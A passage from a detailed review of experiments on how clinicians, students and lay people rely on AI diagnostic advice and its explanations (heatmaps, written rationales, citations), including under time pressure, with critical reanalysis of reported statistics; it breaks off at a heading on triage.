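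Thirty-five Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees each viewed up to 25 brain MRI scans and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first without help, again after seeing the AI's grade, and a third time after seeing the heatmap. Their average accuracy was 82.5 percent without help, 87.7 percent with the AI's grade and 88.5 percent with the heatmap as well. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0 percent.

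The participants changed only 13 of 759 answers after seeing the heatmap. Nine changes were right and four were wrong. The finding that 31 percent of changes were wrong is therefore based on only four answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 61 percent. After seeing the AI's grade alone, they changed 44 answers, 8 of them (18 percent) wrongly. These numbers are too small to show that heatmaps prompted worse changes than the grades did.

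The counts of answers at each stage also show how the participants did when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| Stage | Correct when the AI was right (670 answers) | Correct when the AI was wrong (89 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| After the AI's grade | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| After the heatmap | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

Participants lost eight correct answers because of wrong grades from the AI, and with the heatmap they regained a net total of one. They were not especially gullible, since they kept 84 percent of their correct first judgments when the advice was wrong (RSR), but they corrected only 38 percent of their errors when it was right (RAIR). The heatmap did not help them identify which of their disagreements with the AI to reconsider.

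Jin and colleagues attribute this to the content of the heatmaps, which gave no explicit reasons and did not describe clinical features that would help a doctor spot a wrong grade. Choosing the most faithful method did not make the maps informative to a neurosurgeon. The participants' ratings of how closely each heatmap matched their own judgment, on a scale from 0 to 10, support this explanation. One map shown with a correct grade averaged only 3.1, while another shown with a wrong grade averaged 6.7, although the researchers raise doubts about that tumour's true grade.

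The heatmap may have looked less useful than it was because participants saw it only after committing to an answer twice, and people seldom change an answer they have just confirmed. Cabitza (2023) studied 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans and 44 people reading heart tracings, and found that readers who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate than those who judged first. Explanations had no effect or a harmful one in some of those arrangements, so there is little sign that a different order would make them a safeguard. The AI-first results are more relevant to emergency alerts, which usually come before the doctor has formed a view.

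### Trust and accuracy

If heatmaps do so little for accuracy, why do developers keep adding them? One reason may be that clinicians often like them. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The review does not include the Michigan study or the 2024 experiment with boxes. For studies that measured an outcome explicitly, it counts how many found that explanations helped:

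| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On these counts, explanations improved decisions almost as often as they improved trust, but the count for decisions is too high. It includes the neurosurgeon study as a success because accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, although nearly all of that gain came from the AI's grade, not the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the review.

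The gap between trust and accuracy is clearer in the more rigorous studies. The reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. One was a survey in which 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high marks for clarity and trust, but a survey cannot show whether anyone diagnosed better. Three others looked at what clinicians decided:

- The neurosurgeons gained nothing significant from heatmaps.
- Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the AI's explanations grew more detailed, while their trust did not change.
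- Forty-five emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions with heatmaps for suspected COVID-19 pneumonia during routine work, and did not change their diagnoses.

Trust can also stay level while behaviour changes. In the 2024 experiment, boxes raised physicians' accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right, but they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful or feel significantly more confident with boxes. The neurosurgeons' average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its test results, before they had seen any heatmaps, and was 6.6 after they had used the AI and its heatmaps on the scans. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they trust an explanation will therefore learn little about whether it improves their decisions.

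The safety results deserve the most attention but come from the fewest studies. Both positive results came from designs meant to make clinicians think harder. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86 percent of the time even on cases the researchers knew it had misclassified. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases and explanations built on clinical concepts look more promising than heatmaps. That is plausible, but their strongest supporting study tested 118 people who were not medical experts.

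Heatmaps did help the radiologists in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, described earlier, who became more accurate and overruled more wrong advice. A heatmap may work better for finding a visible lesion than for grading a tumour or choosing between causes of respiratory failure, because the doctor can look at the marked spot and see whether anything is there. No experiment described here has compared those tasks directly.

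### What the online cases leave out

In the main experiments, participants reviewed written cases or stored images at a computer. They could not examine the patient, call a colleague or wait for another test, any of which might have exposed the wrong advice. They also had no crowded ward to manage. An editorial published with the Michigan study predicted that the usual time pressures would make errors from automation bias worse, but the study did not test this.

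The error rates were mostly artificial. The biased model supplied the advice in half of the Michigan study's AI cases, and a quarter of the advice in the 2024 experiment was wrong. Researchers need high rates to collect enough errors, but the rate determines whether the AI looks helpful. By the Michigan study's figures, AI with heatmaps would lower average accuracy by about 2 points if half of all cases received biased advice, and raise it by nearly 4 points if only 5 percent did. Rare errors may also be harder to catch, since a doctor whose software has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to inspect the next heatmap.

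None of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes. A wrong answer about respiratory failure lowers diagnostic accuracy by the same amount whether it leads to a few unnecessary doses of antibiotics or delays the treatment the patient needed.

In the Michigan study, biased advice that came with an explanation was also always paired with a heatmap of irrelevant features. No clinician saw such a heatmap beside good advice, or a convincing heatmap of the lungs beside biased advice. Those two mismatches hurt performance in the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues. The Michigan study instead paired wrong advice with wrong heatmaps, the combination most likely to reveal an error.

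## Experiments with written explanations and citations

A written rationale states the reason for the AI's advice, which users have to infer from a heatmap. Users generally prefer text, and in several experiments it persuaded them to accept both right and wrong advice. Experts seem less easily persuaded than novices, but many still give up a correct answer when a wrong one comes with evidence that looks relevant.

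### Text and heatmaps in all four combinations

Kayser and colleagues tested the two mismatches that the Michigan study left out. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. In one block they saw only the AI's suggested finding, and in the others they also saw a heatmap, a written rationale or both. The AI's suggestions were correct for 70 percent of the images. Participants thought they were using four different AI models, but a single model made all the suggestions.

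Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

| Advice | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | With text alone, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. |
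| Right | Wrong | Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. |
| Right | Right | Participants were most likely to call the finding "definitely" present. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Poor heatmaps helped participants notice that the AI was wrong. |

For the last two rows combined, participants were 7.1 points more accurate with text and a heatmap than with text alone, and 4.3 or 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation (the paper gives both figures). Text alone did not improve accuracy.

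Text explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not its advice was right. People accepted 67.3 percent of its suggestions when they had text explanations, against an average of 63.8 percent in the other three blocks. This improved their accuracy when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. They also reacted less to factual errors in text than to errors in heatmaps, so they were not using the text mainly to check the advice.

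A heatmap may help because it can contradict the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt both. Participants took 43.1 seconds per image with text and a heatmap, only 0.3 seconds longer than with text alone.

Participants ranked text alone highest on average and heatmaps alone lowest, below no explanation. They guessed that the model with heatmaps was 17 percent less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that followed its doctors' preferences might therefore buy text alone, the format with which doctors were worst at rejecting wrong advice. But the combination of text and heatmap, which worked better, ranked a close second, and slightly more participants made it their first choice than text alone.

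The comparisons between formats are more reliable than those between the rows of the table. Kayser and colleagues selected X-rays for which their model had produced good or bad explanations, rather than writing a true and a false rationale for the same X-ray. The X-rays with good explanations may therefore have differed from those with bad ones in other ways, such as how hard they were to read.

### Lay people judging moles

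*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four forms of AI advice in two larger experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The results below are from the 2025 version.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. A separate image classifier had made the diagnoses, so GPT-4V was justifying conclusions it had not reached.

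AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows how much accuracy changed with each form of advice:

| Form of advice | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The forms that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the rationale added 4.8 points in the first case and cost 6.5 in the second. The rule from the section on standards gives the weight of an error, k, at which the two balance:

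k = (0.833 × 4.8) / (0.167 × 6.5) = 3.7

That is close to the threshold of about 3.5 for the medical students in Wuhan, although the task, participants and AI were all different. It is also uncertain, because the researchers' adjusted estimate of the extra loss from text, 4.8 points, has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

The rationales rarely described signs that were not there. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's rationale correctly described the mole as asymmetric. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetric too. A lay person, unlike a dermatologist, would not know that and would see only a medical criterion that the mole appears to meet. Lay people also followed correct advice more readily when it came with text that dermatologists had rated poor than when it came with poor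 heatmaps or poorly matched images, so the quality of the reasoning did not explain the text's appeal.

### What the physicians' results support

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, which was to enter up to three diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs without a patient history or an examination. The AI was correct about 79 percent of the time.

Accounts of the result differ. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, written for MIT, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone and that incorrect assistance did not mislead them. According to the paper's own abstract, the physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. DHInsights reports that the gain was smaller with written rationales than with the prediction alone, but that the difference was not statistically significant.

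The detailed results mostly support DHInsights. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time without help. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 points when a rationale came with it. The rationale group gained 8.1 points less, but the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. Physicians did better with an explained prediction than with no AI, but there is no evidence that the explanation helped, and it may have reduced the gain. The abstract's wording is too generous, because wrong advice had no measurable benefit or harm. It changed accuracy by only 0 to 2 points, which could easily be chance.

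The lack of harm is weak evidence that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their unaided answers were right only 11.5 percent of the time, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to change. About half of them, some 76 people, answered before they saw the AI's advice, and each then received wrong advice two or three times. If their unaided accuracy on those cases was typical, wrong advice could have overturned only about 22 correct first answers, or five or six for each form of explanation.

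Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a physician first thinks a rash is eczema, the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease, and the true cause is a skin lymphoma. If the AI's rationale persuades her to write "Lyme disease", her score stays at zero, but she now misses the cancer for a different reason and perhaps with more confidence.

### Students who were close to guessing

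Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, varied only the truth of the explanation. They randomly divided 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main hospital placements, into three groups of 37. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. One group received no explanations, another received correct ones, and the third received misleading ones. The misleading explanations often started from true statements and drew a false conclusion.

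Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives these results:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 3) | Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading text promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

The questions probably had five options, because one particular wrong answer accounted for a quarter of the control group's errors, as would happen if students chose evenly among the four wrong answers. If so, guessing would score 20 percent on average, and usually between about 17 and 23 percent over 925 answers. The control group's 21 percent is therefore no better than chance.

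Students in the misleading group chose the promoted answer in about 64 percent of all their responses (70 percent of the 91 percent they got wrong), compared with about 20 percent in the control group. If their other responses were guesses spread evenly over the remaining four options, 9 percent of all responses would be correct, which matches the observed score. The trial therefore shows that plausible text can steer people who do not know the answer, but it cannot show that text makes people abandon what they know, because these students had almost no relevant knowledge.

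Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. This asymmetry is hard to interpret, because students who knew nothing and readily followed misleading text should also have followed correct text, which would have raised their scores far above 23 percent. According to Solan, both kinds of explanation were similar in length and format, so those features do not account for the difference. The correct explanations may have pointed less directly to an answer. In the Wuhan experiment, where the students were more advanced, explanations of correct advice did improve accuracy.

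Both correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale. Students who read correct explanations were more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones, while those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that uncertainty prompts students to seek advice. A junior doctor alone at night who knows nothing about a rare poisoning, and so phones a senior colleague, may be safer than one who believes a false account of it. Ong and colleagues also note that the exam setting was artificial, with no supervisor to question the AI's reasoning.

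### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Radiologists have much more knowledge they can use to test a rationale. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The first was a short answer with little or no explanation, the second was a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, and the third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

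| Output | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over working alone | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 points, but part of that gap may come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason also changed its diagnoses. In one case, a woman had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye when it reasoned step by step, but its list of five diagnoses did not include melanoma.

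Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of the output's correctness. Step-by-step reasoning still performed best when they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Its advantage disappeared when they used only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0 percent with reasoning, 95.8 percent with lists and 89.6 percent with short answers. The researchers object that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. Even so, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reading the reasoning.

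They also counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | Its explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time whether it gave its reasoning or a short answer, even though the reasoning was three times as long. They followed wrong diagnoses more often when it listed five possible diagnoses, so the researchers' suggestion that reasoning helps physicians spot mistakes holds only in comparison with the lists. The researchers think such a list may falsely seem complete, so that readers stop looking for a diagnosis that is not on it.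 The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases.

The second row also suggests that radiologists were not checking the reasoning, since they accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong than when it was right. They may have judged the diagnosis against the images and paid little attention to the explanation. That is a sensible way to use advice, and it protects patients from a bad explanation as long as the user can read the images independently.

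### Why a citation both helps and harms

Unlike a rationale, a citation seems to give readers something outside the model to check the answer against. Chanda and colleagues, whose overall reliance figures appear in the first section, built a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and displays the passages it used. The 46 physicians in their study worked in dermatology, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. They first answered each of 16 questions without the system, then saw its answer and passages. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own.

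Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they treated advice that conflicted with their own answer depended heavily on how they had rated the citations:

| Situation | What the physician should do | No citation rated as supportive | At least one rated as supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Adopt the advice | 34% did (17 of 50) | 77% did (93 of 121) |
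| Physician right, system wrong | Keep the first answer | 92% did (23 of 25) | 35% did (8 of 23) |

The same cue has both effects because in both rows the physician disagrees with the system and does not know which of them is wrong. A passage that seems to support the system's answer gives her a reason to change her mind, and she often does. This counts as appropriate reliance if she was wrong at first and as overreliance if she was right, although her reasoning may have been the same in both cases.

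Suppose a doctor correctly avoids a certain drug for a pregnant patient's rash, but the software recommends it and cites a genuine guideline passage that lists it as the first choice for that rash. The passage is true but doesn't cover pregnancy. If the patient were not pregnant and the doctor had chosen a weaker treatment, the same passage would be a good reason to switch. To tell the two cases apart, the doctor has to notice what the passage omits.

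Citations did carry some information. On 192 questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8 percent of the time when they did not. Those percentages imply that about 143 of 168 right answers had a supportive citation (85 percent), but so did about 11 of 24 wrong ones (46 percent):

0.85 / 0.46 = 1.9

Seeing a supportive citation should therefore nearly double a physician's odds that the system is right. A physician who thinks it equally likely that she or the system is right should move to about 65 percent in favour of the system. One who is 90 percent sure of her own answer should still be about 83 percent sure. If physicians were initially that sure of many of the 15 answers they changed from right to wrong, the citations influenced them too much, but Chanda and colleagues do not report how sure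 the physicians were at the start.

The experiment also does not prove that the citations caused the changes. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged its sources more favorably. The researchers told them to judge support separately from correctness, but that may not have prevented this. The 35 percent figure is based on 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 percent. No group saw the answers without citations, so removing them might reduce or increase overreliance.

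Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the matter. Right and wrong answers would come with a passage that supports them, one that only shares their topic, one that contradicts them, or no passage. The researchers also suggest that software should indicate whether a source establishes the answer or only matches its subject. That would help if the software could do it reliably, but a model that has misjudged a passage once may misjudge it again.

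### Where expertise protects

Xu and colleagues compare experience levels most directly, because 320 medical students attempted the same skin diagnoses as the primary care physicians. The students were more likely to be "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only on cases the AI also got right. The estimated difference was 6.7 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Xu told MIT that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while novices use its explanation to form one.

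However, the measure does not distinguish deference from ignorance. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have about a three in four chance of giving no correct answers on the two or three cases the AI got wrong. The researchers would then count that physician as deferential if all the physician's correct answers were on cases the AI got right. Students may have looked more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

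A clearer benefit was that physicians who saw written rationales were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This pattern held even when the AI was wrong, but among lay people, rationales for wrong advice weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. The benefit for physicians may matter more to patients than a few points of accuracy on a photograph, because a physician who has good reason to be unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist.

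Expertise thus protects users best when they know enough about the case to see that a reason fails. The dermatology physicians who found no support in the citations kept 23 of 25 correct answers. Their knowledge helped much less when a passage was relevant but did not settle the question. Users also cannot tell from their expertise whether a rationale is faithful.

Experience in one field does not carry over fully to another. The primary care physicians were experienced doctors but rarely recognised the skin diseases in the photographs. An emergency doctor who gets advice about an unusual poisoning may be as unfamiliar with it as they were with those diseases, or may even be guessing, like the students who guessed.

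Seeing the AI's advice first may further weaken the protection that expertise provides. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's diagnosis and written rationale before they had formed a view, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any form of explanation. Columbia DBMI calls this the weak point in the experts' "firewall". But each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so the increase is about four people. Final accuracy was also much the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues nonetheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The readers in Cabitza's study, described in the previous section, were more accurate when the AI answered first, so the best order remains uncertain.

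Wrong advice can mislead even physicians trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. Those assigned to suggestions with deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those assigned to error-free suggestions.

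## Experiments with clinicians and triage under time pressure

The clinicians in the previous two sections mostly worked at their own pace. To test whether urgency makes people rely more on AI advice, researchers have to give them the same task with more and with less time. A study of pathology staff and two experiments with lay people did this. Three other studies described an urgent situation, such as a patient with sepsis or a hospital running out of beds, but did not vary the time available. Together, these studies give some support to the idea that hurried people rely more on advice, but none measured whether a shorter deadline makes people check explanations less.

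### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The pathology study involved 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, and most had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA, and the researchers used a threshold of 25 percent. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

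In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had participants judge 20 images of tissue alone and, at least two weeks later, judge the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. They chose ten seconds because the fastest person in their pilot took that long on average. When three-quarters of the time had gone, the software blurred both the tissue and the AI's output. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

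The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many others. As an explanation, it displayed the cell it was most confident was a tumour cell and the cell it was most confident was not. Participants could also switch on coloured dots showing how it had classified the cells. A pathologist could use the dots to check whether the model had mistaken inflamed tissue for tumour, but could hardly do so in seven and a half seconds.

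Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give the fullest results:

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those overturned judgments | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

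On average, hurried experts with AI were more accurate than unhurried experts without it. Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone used the AI in the second round.

The countdown did not change how often wrong advice overturned a right judgment, meaning one on the correct side of the 25 percent threshold. This happened 19 times in each condition, or in 7 percent of all AI-assisted estimates. With so few cases, a rough calculation allows a true change of about four percentage points in either direction. The 7 percent rate also counts estimates where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave way when a right judgment met wrong advice, and it is not comparable with the RSR figures in earlier sections. Across both conditions, the AI's advice overturned 38 right judgments and corrected 29 wrong ones.

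In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the overturned judgments were further from the truth. The evidence for this is weak. The difference is 8.4 points, but the errors varied so much that its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +21.

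The increase in the weight given to advice is statistically significant (p = 0.017). The researchers calculated it as

weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the expert's unaided estimate. Suppose a pathologist first says 20 percent and the AI says 40. A weight of 0.48 gives a final estimate of 29.6 percent, and a weight of 0.54 gives 30.8. Both are above the 25 percent threshold, which illustrates how experts could lean harder on the AI without changing sides more often.

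The formula also counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a move away from the advice. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, so part of the increase may be noise. A regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result. The AI's influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the influence of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

The researchers had also expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice because it matches what one already thinks. When the AI disagreed with an expert, they measured how much of the gap remained in the expert's final answer. The figure fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, which they interpret as weaker confirmation bias. But giving more weight to the AI's estimate shrinks the remaining gap, so this is largely the same finding. Participants' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65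 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

Experts with more experience gave the AI less weight. Everyone who saw the AI's estimate could also see its explanation, but the researchers did not record who looked at it. So the experiment cannot show whether the explanation increased reliance on the AI or whether hurried experts ignored it. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a time limit on each one.

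### Lay people treating imaginary patients

An earlier study found a larger effect, but in people with no medical training. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its choice, such as low blood pressure, which participants could check against the rules on the screen. Those under time pressure saw one clock for the whole shift and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien.

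The researchers defined overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clocks. When the advice came with the question, overreliance was 51 percent without clocks and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked against the clock kept hurrying once it was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

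The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with clocks or without:

| Help | Seconds per alien | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no clocks | 86 | 66% | |
| No AI, clocks | 44 | 51% | |
| Advice with the question, no clocks | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice with the question, clocks | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer, no clocks | 79 | 79% | 36% |
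| Advice after own answer, clocks | 55 | 76% | 44% |

When the advice came with the question, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.008) but lowered accuracy by only 3. One reason is that adopting a second-best medicine counted as overreliance but still earned half marks. A person with a queue of patients might reasonably accept an adequate answer to save time. At these speeds, a hurried participant would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 16, and so would get more right and more wrong in total.

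Time pressure had less effect when people answered before seeing the advice. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people start from the first answer they encounter and adjust it with effort, so those in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. If so, people in a hurry should stay closer to the AI's advice if they see it first, and closer to their own answer if they form that first. They cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider after seeing its advice. The pathologists, who saw the AI's estimate together with the tissue, moved towards the AI.

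This account does not explain every result. A third group in the second experiment got a random mix of no advice, advice with the question and advice after their own answer. Their overreliance was 50 percent without clocks and 44 percent with them. Older experiments on automation also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which they relied on it less.

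Participants who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the shift, adopting many of its bad recommendations, tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55 percent when the advice came with the question and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing the advice. Slowing such users down might help, but in an emergency the delay can also do harm.

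The reasons in this study were short, and anyone could check them against the rule list on the screen. A doctor who reads that "recent surgery" raised a sepsis score has no such list. Participants also never saw a recommendation without its reason, so the results do not isolate the effect of the reasons.

### Intensive-care doctors with unsafe advice

In a more realistic study at a simulation suite at Imperial College London, intensive-care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis. Each doctor could examine a mannequin, read a chart and a monitor, and question a nurse played by a researcher. The doctor then prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. Too much or too little of either can kill. A large screen then displayed an AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could change the prescription.

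The researchers invented the AI's advice, which recommended safe doses for four of each doctor's six patients and extreme overdoses or underdoses for the other two. The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important facts about the patient, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

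In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and let through about 13 of 76. The abstract reports a 92 percent rejection rate, but this includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, which a doctor who has to act within a minute may not be able to get.

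The doctors would also have stopped 29 percent of the recommendations the researchers considered safe, or about 44 of 152. Experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis, and the doctors may have been wary because the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients.

Doctors who rejected a dose may still have moved towards it. After unsafe advice, they changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what doctors would normally prescribe, so even a partial move towards one could be large. On average, their final doses remained far from the unsafe recommendations.

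Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot:

| Average fixations per patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each explanation | 75 | 94 |

Doctors looked significantly more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. They also looked more at the explanations, but that increase was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a real one. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself, but by the study's averages the four explanations together accounted for 76 of the 258 extra fixations. Doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not match how much they looked at it.

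The explanations for each patient were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe, although a real system could hardly have the same reasons for recommending very different doses. The doctors therefore could not use the explanations to tell safe doses from unsafe ones, and most of them probably recognised the unsafe doses because they were extreme. The experiment does not show how doctors would respond to an unsafe dose with a poor explanation or a convincing one. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations made doctors more or less likely to accept unsafe advice.

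The study also provides little evidence about urgency. Festor and colleagues state that the doctors were under no time pressure, and each patient took 5.4 minutes on average. Even so, the doctors did not look significantly more at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, since the doses were so extreme. With a subtler error, a doctor would have to recheck the patient's data, and a deadline would matter more.

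### Triage with AI

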